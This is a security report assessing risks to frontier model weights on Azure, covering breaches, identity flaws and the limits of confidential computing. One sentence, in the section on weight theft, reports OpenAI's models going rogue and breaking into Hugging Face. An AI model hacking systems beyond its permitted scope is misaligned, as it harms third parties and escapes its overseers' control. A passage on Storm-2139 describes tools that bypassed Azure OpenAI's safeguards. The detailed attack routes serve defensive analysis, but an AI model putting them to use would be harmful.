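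Midnight Blizzard's permissions are harder to judge because Microsoft described the old application's access only as "elevated." Robbins (2024), who reconstructed the attack for the security firm SpecterOps in *Microsoft Breach*, thinks the hackers took over the application by adding their own credential. According to Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, SpecterOps also inferred that the hackers probably had a permission called AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All.

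If that is right, the hackers could have reached much more than mail. WA SOC's *Guidance following nation state attack on Microsoft* (2024), from the Western Australian government's security centre, describes how. Whoever has this permission can give any application, including their own, any other application permission. One of those lets them assign themselves any role in the tenant, including Global Administrator, the most powerful. The security company Mitiga also thinks the application had either an equally powerful role or a permission that could lead to one. These are outsiders' inferences, but what Microsoft says the hackers did is hard to explain if the application had few privileges.

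A Global Administrator can normally also take control of the tenant's Azure resources, including its storage. If anyone at Microsoft had kept a copy of a model's weights in the corporate tenant, such as for research, the hackers may have been only a few steps from reading it. There is no public evidence that anyone did. The models Microsoft serves to customers should be in the production environment, which has its own accounts, and there is no sign that the hackers got into it.

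Missing permissions do not always stop an intruder for long. Microsoft (2026) describes attacks on some of its customers by a group it calls Storm-2949. When one attempt failed because the group lacked sufficient permissions, it took over three more accounts. The group also copied files from the victims' cloud storage.

Encryption might have protected the weights less than it appears to. Cloud storage commonly decrypts a file automatically for any account allowed to read it, so a thief who controls such an account does not need the key. The key is a separate obstacle only if the owner keeps it in another system with tighter access.

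There is no sign that either group had a key to any model's weights. Midnight Blizzard found other secrets in Microsoft's email and saw some of its source code. Source code can show an intruder where a server gets its keys and which account it uses to retrieve them, but Microsoft has not said which repositories the group reached.

Stealing model weights would have meant moving far more data than stealing the mail did. If the State Department's 60,000 emails averaged 100 kilobytes, they came to 6 gigabytes, and a one-terabyte model is about 170 times larger. Mailboxes are also built so that their owners can read them from anywhere, whereas a store of weights doesn't need to send files to the public internet. Neither group showed that it could open a network route out of such a store.

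If the attackers had found a route to the weights, six weeks would have been plenty of time to copy them. At a steady rate, moving a terabyte in that time takes only about 2.2 megabits per second, less than a typical high-definition video stream. An alarm designed to catch sudden large transfers could easily miss it.

Both groups had weeks of access, but they spent that time in mail systems, where an intruder reading messages looks much like an employee doing the same. Very few people or programs have a reason to read a frontier model's weights, so a new one doing so should be noticed sooner if someone is monitoring access.

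The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it had its own records of who opened its mail and its own rule for checking them. OpenAI could detect unauthorized access to its weights on Azure in the same way only if Microsoft gave it comparable records. The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data, including access by the provider itself, and give customers those logs at no extra charge. It is unclear whether the recommendation would cover a model that Microsoft holds under a licence and runs as its own service.

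### How reassuring is it that nobody found evidence?

On the reassuring interpretation, Microsoft guards weights much better than email, and neither group got past the extra protection. Microsoft describes its production environment as highly isolated. Staff there undergo background checks and use dedicated accounts, special workstations and hardware sign-in devices. They cannot use email or browse the web from inside the environment. Wiz, which criticised Microsoft's handling of the incident, found no evidence that Storm-0558 had broken into it.

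Microsoft could also trace the forged tokens in mail unusually well, because its own identity service no longer used the 2016 key and every token signed with it had to be Storm-0558's work. For much of the time the group may have had the key, AI models were a less obvious target than they are now, since ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022.

The theft of the signing key weakens this argument. Microsoft's policy was that signing keys must never leave production, yet Storm-0558 got one. Either the key left by mistake or somebody took it from inside, and either way the isolation failed to protect one of the company's most valuable secrets. Model weights are much less likely to leave production unnoticed because they are so much larger than a key. Still, a crash dump from a model server might include any weights that were in the machine's main memory. Microsoft now prohibits staff from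 taking such material out of production.

The more worrying interpretation is that an intruder who can forge identities could get past nearly every other control, because those controls depend on identity. The system that grants permission, the one that releases decryption keys and the one that approves temporary access all check who made the request. If the forgeries were good enough to fool all three, the intruder could pass each check as a different authorised employee. Even requiring two people to approve access to the weights would not help much if the intruder could pose as both.

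Finding nothing is also stronger evidence against a theft if the search was likely to detect one. Suppose that, before the search, there was a 5 percent chance that a group had copied weights. If the search had a 90 percent chance of detecting such a theft in the logs, finding nothing lowers the 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. If it had a 30 percent chance, finding nothing lowers it only to about 3.6 percent.

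Microsoft's logs let it search for forged tokens in mail in 2023, but it no longer had logs that would show what Storm-0558 took in 2021. Wiz concluded that Microsoft could account for only part of the group's activity between April 2021 and May 2023, and that the group might have had the key for two years and used it on other services. The Board shared some of this concern, because Microsoft did not know how it had lost the key and so could not be sure it had fixed the weakness responsible.

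Neither group very probably took any weights. Both had limited aims, and there is no trace of the several further steps that copying a model would have required. It is far less clear what would have happened if either group had wanted a model. Storm-0558 would have needed a store that accepted its tokens, and Midnight Blizzard would have needed a way from the corporate environment into production. Those are serious obstacles, but Storm-0558 had already obtained a key from the most protected part of Microsoft's network, and Midnight Blizzard had already crossed from a test tenant into the corporate one.

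### The Board's verdict

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Storm-0558 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred." It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said it needed an overhaul. The Board cited a series of avoidable errors, Microsoft's failure to notice the stolen key, and its slow correction of its post about the crash dump. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors in that post were "not material," but the Board disagreed. Midnight Blizzard's attack was outside the review, but the Board considered it further evidence that Microsoft had not yet given security enough priority.

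Other cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or revealed the attack. Google, for example, relies as much as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token would not be in the database, so it would fail even with a valid signature. Microsoft could also have prevented this attack by replacing the 2016 key on schedule.

A judgment about Microsoft's security culture applies to more systems than a list of bugs does. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its mail system within weeks, but the habits that left an old key and an old test application in place could have left similar weaknesses near model weights.

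Microsoft cooperated fully with the Board and replaced its other signing keys. A month after the review came out, it expanded the Secure Future Initiative. Robert Joyce, who served on the Board, later credited the company with "significant effort" to replace outdated technology and improve basic security (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). Microsoft also wrote that its current rules would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the test tenant today. It promised to apply current standards to its older systems immediately, even where that disrupted its business.

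## What have other incidents shown about Azure and Microsoft's AI systems?

Nobody has shown that any of Microsoft's other known security incidents gave an attacker a frontier model's weights, but several reveal routes a thief could use. Some are much simpler than forging a token or working through a chain of old accounts.

### A storage link that stayed open for three years

In June 2023, researchers at Wiz found that anyone could download 38 terabytes of private files from Microsoft's AI research division. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the division had published some image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading them from Azure. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone with the link in without an account or password. This token gave access to the entire storage account instead of just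 the models.

The other files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link had been on GitHub since July 2020. When it expired in October 2021, someone extended it to 2051. Microsoft cancelled it on June 24, 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

It is not known whether anyone besides Wiz used the link in those three years. Microsoft (2023) wrote that the exposure had put no customer data or other internal services at risk, but did not say whether anyone else had opened the files. It may not have been able to tell, because according to Wiz, Azure logs the use of such links in detail only if the owner turns on logging for that storage account. The default usage statistics go back 93 days, less than a tenth of the time this link was open.

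Neither company mentions a confidential model among the files, and Microsoft meant the image models to be public. But if a researcher had saved a copy of a secret model in the same account, a stranger could have downloaded it without signing in. The copy's size might not have drawn attention either, since 38 terabytes is enough for 38 copies of MAI-Thinking-1 at one byte per weight. A copy there would have opened one of the attack routes on RAND's list, extra copies in less secure places.

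An administrator who checked the account's settings would have thought it was private, because Azure has no central record of these links. Microsoft has since revoked public access to 732,000 resources, but these may therefore not include accounts exposed in this way. Microsoft's scanner found the link, but the company wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause and now searches for any SAS token that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long. It recommends that links expire within an hour.

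The link also let people overwrite files. The image models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in them and infected everyone who downloaded them. The ability to overwrite files might have been more useful to a thief looking for weights than the private files, because people who download research models may well work near more valuable ones.

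### Stolen access and stolen weights

Criminals have exploited Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, which collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services. The group's tools bypassed the safeguards of services including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sold OpenAI's models. The group resold the access to people who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, seized a website under a court order, and in February 2025 named four developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It did not say how long the group had been active.

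Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to access models running on Microsoft's servers. These credentials let the holder send requests and receive answers, but no number of them would give a thief the weights. Microsoft can cancel stolen credentials, which leaves the thief with only the text and images already saved, but nobody can revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

Stolen access can still do some of the same harm. Storm-2139's customers could get material that the service would normally refuse to produce, at least until Microsoft intervened. A state could also use stolen accounts for distillation. A billion tokens of answers is about 4 gigabytes of text, less than half a percent of the size of a one-terabyte model, so a limit on outgoing data designed to protect weights would not stop distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*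 (Martindale, 2026) reports that distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to prevent than direct attacks.

The Storm-2139 case shows that some customers are careless with credentials. It provides hardly any evidence about how well Microsoft guards model weights, because the group did not need access to them.

### The walls between customers

Azure relies on Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, to keep customers out of each other's tenants. In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could have taken over almost any tenant.

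*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) traces the problem to two weaknesses. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on users' behalf when communicating with each other, and an old interface for managing Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. As a result, Mollema could use a token from his own test tenant to impersonate any user in someone else's tenant, including a Global Administrator.

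Customers could not have prevented this with stricter settings, because the tokens bypassed their sign-in rules. An intruder could also have read a tenant's directory of users and permissions without leaving any logs. Changes usually left a record, but they would have looked like the work of a legitimate administrator to anyone who didn't know what to look for.

Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it and found no sign of abuse in its own records. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the official entry for the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. How long the flaw had existed is not public.

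An attacker posing as a Global Administrator could have opened the storage of a lab that kept its weights in Azure and relaxed the network rules that restrict where data can go. If the lab also kept its decryption keys in Azure, the attacker could probably have reached those too. Copying the weights would still have taken hours or days, and an alert security team might have noticed the changes, but it would have had to suspect its most senior administrator. Keeping the keys outside Azure would have made the weights safer, at least in storage.

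This matters most for weights in tenants that other companies control, such as Claude's on Azure today, but Microsoft's own tenants were also vulnerable. Mollema expected an attacker moving from tenant to tenant to compromise Microsoft's among the first, because its consultants often have guest accounts with customers. He thought the flaw affected every tenant except probably those in separate national clouds. If he was right, the flaw might have extended to the environment where Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, although that environment has its own accounts and restrictions.

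Practical 365 points out that the flaw went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative. That is a fair criticism, since separating tenants is one of the initiative's main aims, and an outsider found the flaw while preparing conference talks. Two more problems in Entra became public in 2026:

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | How long it was open | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
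| CVE-2025-55241, reported in July 2025 | Act as any user in almost any tenant | Unknown start; fixed within three days of the report | Microsoft detected none |
| CVE-2026-69836, disclosed in August 2026 | Run code inside Entra ID without an account | Unknown | Microsoft first reported exploitation, then denied it |
| Entra Connect Health, disclosed in November 2026 | Read administrators' email addresses and basic details of tenants | July 23 to November 19, 2026 | Yes |

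*Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one of Microsoft's own engineers found the August flaw, which is a better sign than an outsider finding it. But the ability to run code inside the service that checks everyone's identity could be even more dangerous than control of a single tenant. Microsoft's bulletin originally said that attackers were exploiting the flaw. *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company then changed the bulletin to say there was no exploitation, without immediately explaining why. The first statement may have been a mistake, but outsiders have little basis for deciding which version to believe.

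Attackers did exploit the flaw in Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors customers' identity systems. *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft discovered it on November 9 and deployed a fix ten days later. The attackers could read the data but not change anything. *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) warns that the stolen addresses make phishing easier. A list of administrators would help someone trying to steal model weights for the same reason. Microsoft introduced the flaw in July 2026, more than two and a half years into its security reform, so its security problems do not come only from old systems.

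### Credentials in customers' tenants and on GitHub

Many attackers don't need a flaw in Entra because they can find or steal a working credential. Microsoft traced one automated attack on Azure to compromised service principals, the identities that programs use to sign in. The attackers used them to map cloud resources, delete storage and collect more credentials (Jadhav, 2026, *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*). A model server typically uses an identity like this to load its weights, so an attacker who took over that identity might be able to read the weights.

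Arghire (2026) reported in *Fortune 500 Companies Hit in Azure Data Theft Campaign* that a hacker claimed in August 2026 to have taken millions of records from the Azure tenants of McDonald's, Vodafone and other big companies. Companies like these are the natural customers for MAI Licensed Weights, which run in the customer's own tenant.

States use the same methods, now with help from AI agents. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX, a hacking tool built on AI agents, to speed up an attack through the software supplier ConnectWise. The group could then misuse application credentials across many organisations' Microsoft 365 environments. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that other attackers used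 ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, then let agents act inside the victims' tenants. A developer who accidentally published a secret might once have had some time to notice before anyone misused it, but agents that search continuously leave much less time.

Attackers have also put malicious code into Microsoft's own GitHub projects. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, reached 73 of them, including core Azure projects. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*, the malware was designed to steal credentials when a developer opened the code in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. GitHub disabled the projects while Microsoft investigated.

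Microsoft notified a small number of customers who had downloaded the malicious code, but the total number of downloads is unknown, according to InternetUA's *Хакери заразили код Microsoft вірусом для крадіжки паролів* (2026). One of the projects, Durable Task, had already been breached, and Microsoft reported fixing that breach in mid-May. Either the fix failed or the attackers found another way in, and both possibilities are worrying for a company that relies on approval rules to keep malicious changes out of its code.

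The danger lies in the credentials, because developers who work on Azure and AI tools often have access to valuable systems, and the attackers chose projects that these developers use. The code in these projects was already public, and a frontier model's weights are far too large for an ordinary GitHub project.

Also in June 2026, a researcher published a working attack on GitHub.dev, an online code editor. A developer who clicked on a malicious link could give an attacker full access to all of their private projects, according to Clubic's *Un simple clic peut désormais donner accès à tous vos dépôts GitHub* (2026). Microsoft acknowledged the flaw the next day. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that in November, attackers used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to propose changes to more than 61,000 projects to try to steal cloud credentials.

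### Engineers in China and their "digital escorts"

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, revealed the practice in July 2025. Only US citizens with security clearances may access the department's most sensitive data, so Microsoft had cleared citizens, known as "digital escorts," supervise the engineers. But ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical expertise to police the work. Microsoft's security plan for the department did not mention its operations in China or foreign engineers, according to a copy ProPublica obtained.

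ProPublica reported a risk of espionage but no proven case. However, an escort who could not follow the engineers' work would have been unlikely to notice spying.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department within days of the first report. It would not say whether engineers in other countries would replace them or whether it would keep using escorts. It confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in another government cloud, GCC. In September 2025 the department banned its suppliers from using personnel in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica reported.

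No public evidence shows whether engineers in China, with or without escorts, have maintained machines that hold frontier weights. Microsoft changed its policy for government systems, but its best-known AI services run mainly in the ordinary commercial cloud. It created the escort system to satisfy the Defense Department's citizenship rules. Commercial customers generally have no such rules, so Microsoft would not have needed escorts to let foreign engineers work on machines in the commercial cloud. Model owners could have demanded restrictions in their contracts, but the terms Microsoft and OpenAI have published contain none.

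To judge the risk, an outsider would need to know who can maintain the servers, which countries they work from, and whether their permissions let them read the weights. Location matters even if every engineer is honest, because Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data. Experts told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services.

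The escorts also show that requiring a second person to approve access to weights works only if that person understands what the first is doing. Operators regularly copy weights to new servers, so a command that sends an extra copy to the wrong place could look ordinary to someone who only checks that a maintenance request exists.

### SharePoint on customers' own servers

In July 2025, attackers including Chinese state groups broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The attacks began about two weeks before Microsoft released complete fixes, and affected only the version that customers install on their own servers, not the one Microsoft hosts.

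This incident matters less for weights in Azure, because those weights are not on customers' SharePoint servers and the attack did not give anyone control of Microsoft's cloud. Customers also have to install SharePoint updates themselves, and a flaw stays open on each server until they do, whereas Microsoft could fix Mollema's flaw for every customer at once.

The attacks could still have helped a thief indirectly, because an AI lab that ran its own SharePoint server might have kept passwords or descriptions of its Azure systems there. But the thief would then have had to get into Azure separately, and a lab can avoid this risk by using the hosted version of SharePoint.

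### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the last systematic check, found no confirmed public case of frontier weight theft as of December 2025. Several related incidents have occurred since then, but none involved a known theft of frontier weights. In October 2026, Meta disclosed that hackers had used stolen credentials to take source code and the personal data of 1,500 people from its GitHub projects, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*. Code can help a thief run a stolen model, but it cannot replace the weights. OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident," according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, but no weights are known to have been stolen.

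The lack of a confirmed theft is reasonably good evidence that criminals have not stolen a leading model. They would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, and either would make the theft hard to keep secret. Someone who wanted attention could post the files online, where other people would quickly copy them.

It is much weaker evidence about states. An intelligence service would want to use a stolen model quietly, since publicity would lead the owner to close the route the service had used. The owner might never notice the theft, and if it did, the reporting rules in the EU and California might not require it to tell the public.

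If each theft had an independent 10 percent chance of becoming public, the probability that five thefts would all stay secret would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If the chance were 50 percent, that probability would fall to about 3 percent. The absence of public cases is therefore strong evidence against a series of thefts only if most thefts come to light. RAND's experts believed that most attacks by the best-resourced states do not.

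The Chinese companies that the US government accused of distillation in September 2026 probably did not have the weights of the American models they were copying, since they would then have had less reason to collect billions of tokens from them. But this is only weak evidence about China's intelligence services, which could keep a stolen model to themselves because each company that received a copy would make the theft harder to hide.

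## Can hardware protect weights from the company that hosts them?

Confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted or shielded while they work on it, can protect weights from a host's administrators and from anyone who steals their accounts. It is much weaker against someone who can open a server and attach equipment to it. On Azure, the version large enough for a frontier model was still a technology preview in November 2026.

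Confidential computing is supposed to prevent Microsoft's technicians, or the company itself, from copying Claude even if they ignore a contract that forbids it. If it works, it would answer much of Habryka's argument that a cloud company could steal the models it hosts.

### How the weights reach the chip

Suppose Anthropic wants to run a Claude model on Azure without Microsoft being able to read the weights. Anthropic first encrypts the weights on its own machines and uploads only the encrypted file. The key stays in a key management service that Anthropic controls, preferably outside Azure.

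When the Azure server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. If somebody added a line of code that copied the weights to a disk, the hash would no longer match the one Anthropic expects.

The server's processor and its GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, sign these measurements with keys built into the hardware. This signed evidence is called attestation. Anthropic's verifier sends a fresh random number that the evidence must include, so an attacker can't reuse valid evidence from an earlier check. The verifier checks the signatures against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurements with a list of configurations Anthropic has approved.

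If everything matches, the key service releases the key in a form that only the protected environment can open. The server then decrypts the weights inside protected processor and GPU memory, where the host's administrative tools cannot read them. NVIDIA's published reference design for proprietary models includes a similar key-release process.

The protection slows the system only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports 98 percent of the performance of an unprotected system, so a company would need about 2 percent more machines to serve the same number of requests. This is the chip maker's own figure, and results vary with the model and the settings, but even several times as many extra machines would cost little compared with the value of a frontier model.

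### Who loses access, and who keeps it

An Azure administrator, or a hacker using a stolen administrator account, could still switch off a protected server or copy the encrypted file, but neither action would reveal the weights.

Attestation would have helped against an attacker like Storm-0558, because a key service that relies on it requires a chip's signature as well as a token, and forging a token does not produce that signature.

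The owner can lose this advantage by protecting the list of approved configurations less carefully than the key. If Anthropic kept its list in Azure, an attacker with Global Administrator rights could perhaps add their own configuration and receive the key. The flaw Mollema found in 2025 would have given an attacker those rights in almost any tenant.

Confidential computing does not protect weights from the owner's staff. Somebody at Anthropic has to approve the software, and a bribed employee could approve a version with a hidden copying function, which the hardware would protect just as well as a legitimate version.

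Attackers can also exploit bugs in approved software. Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is free of flaws. A hacker who takes over the program that answers customers' requests is inside the protected area, where the weights are already decrypted. Everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold is called the trusted computing base, and the more software it includes, the more places a hacker can look for bugs. Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* describes a similar problem with signing keys, where the service holding the most valuable key often shares a machine with logging and routing programs that never need it.

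The owner also has to trust the chip maker. Anyone who obtained NVIDIA's signing keys, or forced the company to sign false evidence, could make an unprotected machine look protected. Flaws in the chips can have a similar effect. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google reported in February 2025 a flaw in how AMD processors checked updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. An attacker could use the flaw to load a malicious update on a machine that was supposed to be protecting its customers' data.

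The same timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from protected hardware by studying patterns in encrypted memory. Encrypted memory can therefore leak information about a model without anyone breaking the encryption, although recovering a trillion weights this way would take much more work than demonstrating the method.

Confidential computing does nothing to prevent distillation or cap how much data leaves the server, so it complements the output limits in RAND's scale but cannot replace them.

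### Azure's earlier machines and its key chip

Azure already sells confidential machines with GPUs, but each is far too small for a frontier model. Microsoft lists each machine as having one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory. MAI-Thinking-1 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it would need 11 machines to hold the weights, with little room left for computation. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need six. The machines would also have to exchange data constantly over a network outside the protected hardware.

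NVIDIA's *Now in General Availability* announced the machines for two Azure regions, East US 2 and West Europe. It suggests uses including analysing video, designing cars and letting financial companies analyse data together. Most of these uses protect a customer's data rather than a valuable model. Microsoft quotes early users including Opaque Systems, which said the machines helped remove concerns about privacy and control over data.

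Microsoft's other relevant hardware is the Azure Integrated HSM, a security chip for encryption keys. A program can normally have such a chip use a key but cannot read the key itself. Storm-0558's theft of a signing key shows why this is valuable, since a key that never leaves its chip cannot end up in a crash dump. Microsoft also says it has published firmware, drivers and other software for the chip, which lets outsiders check them for mistakes.

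The chip does less for weights than for signing keys, because a signing key can stay inside the chip while in use and weights cannot. An intruder who controls an ordinary server could let the chip unlock the file and then read the weights from memory. The Integrated HSM therefore works best with confidential computing. It is also Microsoft's own hardware, so an owner of weights who wants to avoid trusting Microsoft would want evidence that the chip runs the published code.

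### The Vera Rubin preview

The newest system comes much closer to the scale a frontier model needs. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* announced a technology preview on November 17, 2026, using NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA describes the whole rack, including the connections between its chips, as a single protected domain.

Microsoft is starting with Confidential Bare Metal Instances, which run the customer's software directly on the server instead of in a virtual machine that the cloud company manages. Microsoft, as the infrastructure operator, is outside the trust boundary, along with the firmware that starts the server and the small motherboard controller that operators use to manage it remotely. The firmware can be outside the boundary because the processor begins a fresh set of measurements after the firmware has run.

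The tenant's operating system is inside the boundary, so the tenant has to secure it, which is a real burden. An attacker who takes control of its core, the kernel, can probably read the weights. Some other designs are meant to stay secure even if the host's operating system is hostile. Microsoft warns that "confidential hardware alone does not exclude authorized applications or tenant administrators."

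The hardware also encrypts the connections between chips. The GPUs that share a model exchange intermediate results for every token, and someone listening in on unencrypted connections might learn a good deal about the model and the customer's request.

Microsoft designed its demonstration around one node, a part of the rack with four GPUs. It works as follows:

1. The node produces a signed token with measurements of the platform's firmware and another with measurements of the tenant's kernel. Each GPU adds measurements of its own firmware and settings.
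2. A small local verifier checks the signatures and confirms that the two tokens belong together. Otherwise an attacker could combine a clean report about one machine with a report about another.
3. The verifier compares the GPU measurements with values that NVIDIA knows to be good, and confirms that all four GPUs are in the confidential mode.
4. The node loads a model with 397 billion weights, splits it among the four GPUs and answers a request.

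At one byte per weight, each GPU holds about 99 gigabytes of that model, slightly more than the total memory of the GPU in an older H100 machine. The demonstration is therefore a considerable advance on what Azure had before.

### From four GPUs to a worldwide service

Four GPUs are one-eighteenth of the rack, and the model is about 40 percent of the size of MAI-Thinking-1. A larger model would need protection that works across nodes, and a popular one would need it across many racks. Microsoft has built a large production cluster of an earlier NVIDIA rack, the GB300 NVL72, for OpenAI's workloads. Two days after the preview, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, 2026) still described extending confidential computing to bare-metal and rack-scale systems as work in progress.

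The local verifier is fine for a demonstration, but an owner in another city needs a remote one that anyone who controls the server can't access. If that remote service fails, no new server can obtain the key, so the model can't expand to more machines when demand suddenly rises.

Software updates would probably cause more trouble than the encryption. Every change to the operating system or the serving software alters the measurements, so the owner has to approve each version before any server can use it. The owner must also withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the machine could start an outdated version with a known flaw, pass attestation and exploit the flaw once the weights are in memory. GPT-6.2 Astra's 28 Azure regions are unlikely to all update at once, so several versions would often have to remain approved together.

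Confidential computing also makes repairs harder, because engineers often diagnose a failed server by examining its memory, which the host should not be able to read. If the owner allows exceptions for debugging, a thief will look for a way to trigger one.

Companies with this much at stake can solve these engineering and cost problems, but a successful demonstration on one node is weak evidence that they already have.

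### Do today's frontier models run this way?

The preview itself cannot be protecting a frontier model that Azure customers already depend on, since Microsoft presents it as a first step toward future products. Other confidential hardware could be. How much it would help depends on who runs the software for each model:

| Weights | Who runs the model | Whom confidential bare metal would shut out |
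|---|---|---|
| Claude on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's staff |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Almost certainly Microsoft | Microsoft's data centre staff, but not the engineers who run the model |
| MAI models in Microsoft's own services | Microsoft | The same as for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| MAI Licensed Weights | The customer, if it rents the server | Microsoft's data centre staff, but not the customer's administrators |

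The design suits Claude best, because Microsoft only supplies the machines. The dates suggest Claude started on Azure without this protection. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure*, reported the launch on June 29. NVIDIA announced on October 21 that it was extending confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, the family that includes the GB300, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Anthropic may have had early access, or may have turned the protection on since.

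Other model developers see a use for it. Sina reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to build Confidential Bare Metal into its Model Vault service. It also lists Azure among the clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, use it to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. This is arguably a harder test than running on Azure, because the customer has the server in its own building.

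For OpenAI's models, the best evidence is an older plan. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* mentions an upcoming preview in which the Azure OpenAI Service would answer requests inside protected hardware. It also says Microsoft had committed to protecting Azure's own infrastructure and services with confidential computing as part of the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft has since acted on that commitment by moving most of its token-signing machines to such hardware. But a planned preview does not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra runs inside protected hardware.

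The hardware would not keep OpenAI's weights from Microsoft as long as Microsoft's engineers choose the software and control the keys. OpenAI would have to hold the keys itself and approve every version of the software that Microsoft wanted to run. Microsoft might well refuse, because its licence entitles it to the weights. More realistically, the hardware could keep the weights from the many people who maintain Azure and limit access to the few engineers who run the model.

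NVIDIA's protections do not extend to Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip, so Maia chips would need equivalent features to protect any copies of MAI-Thinking-1 on them.

Confidential computing usually protects a tenant's data from the host, but with MAI Licensed Weights, Microsoft is the host and would presumably want to keep the weights from the tenant. Confidential bare metal would expose them, because the tenant controls the operating system. Microsoft could put the model in a confidential virtual machine or container running software it had chosen, and release the decryption key only to that software. It could also run the model for the customer on ordinary servers that the customer can't log in to, so the product doesn't need confidential computing. The rule that customers may use the weights only in Azure is compatible with any of these designs.

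### Attacks on the machine itself

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access can defeat this kind of hardware with a $50 device. Their attack, Battering RAM, uses an interposer, which sits between the processor and its memory. The interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls, according to its inventors, quoted by The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. The attack broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used forms of confidential computing, on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD's protections by the same researchers, needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek.

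TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and works on newer DDR5 memory. SC Media attributes it to researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix. They also used an interposer, this time to read the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can recognise repetitions and gradually work out secret keys. According to Unmitigated Risk, the equipment costs about $1,000.

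The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers could extract the keys that chips use to sign attestations, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer look like a protected one. This also defeats NVIDIA's GPU protection where it relies on a confidential virtual machine as its starting point. SecurityWeek describes that reliance as the weakness the researchers exploited. Azure's H100 machines combine a GPU and a confidential virtual machine in this way.

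A thief could then use a stolen cloud credential to copy the encrypted weights and a forged attestation to make the owner's key service release the key to an unprotected machine. The tampered server would not have to be in Microsoft's data centre, because a state could buy a server of the same type and extract its attestation key in a laboratory. The owner can block this by accepting attestations only from individually registered machines, but it would need an accurate list of them from Microsoft, which brings back some of the trust that attestation was meant to remove.

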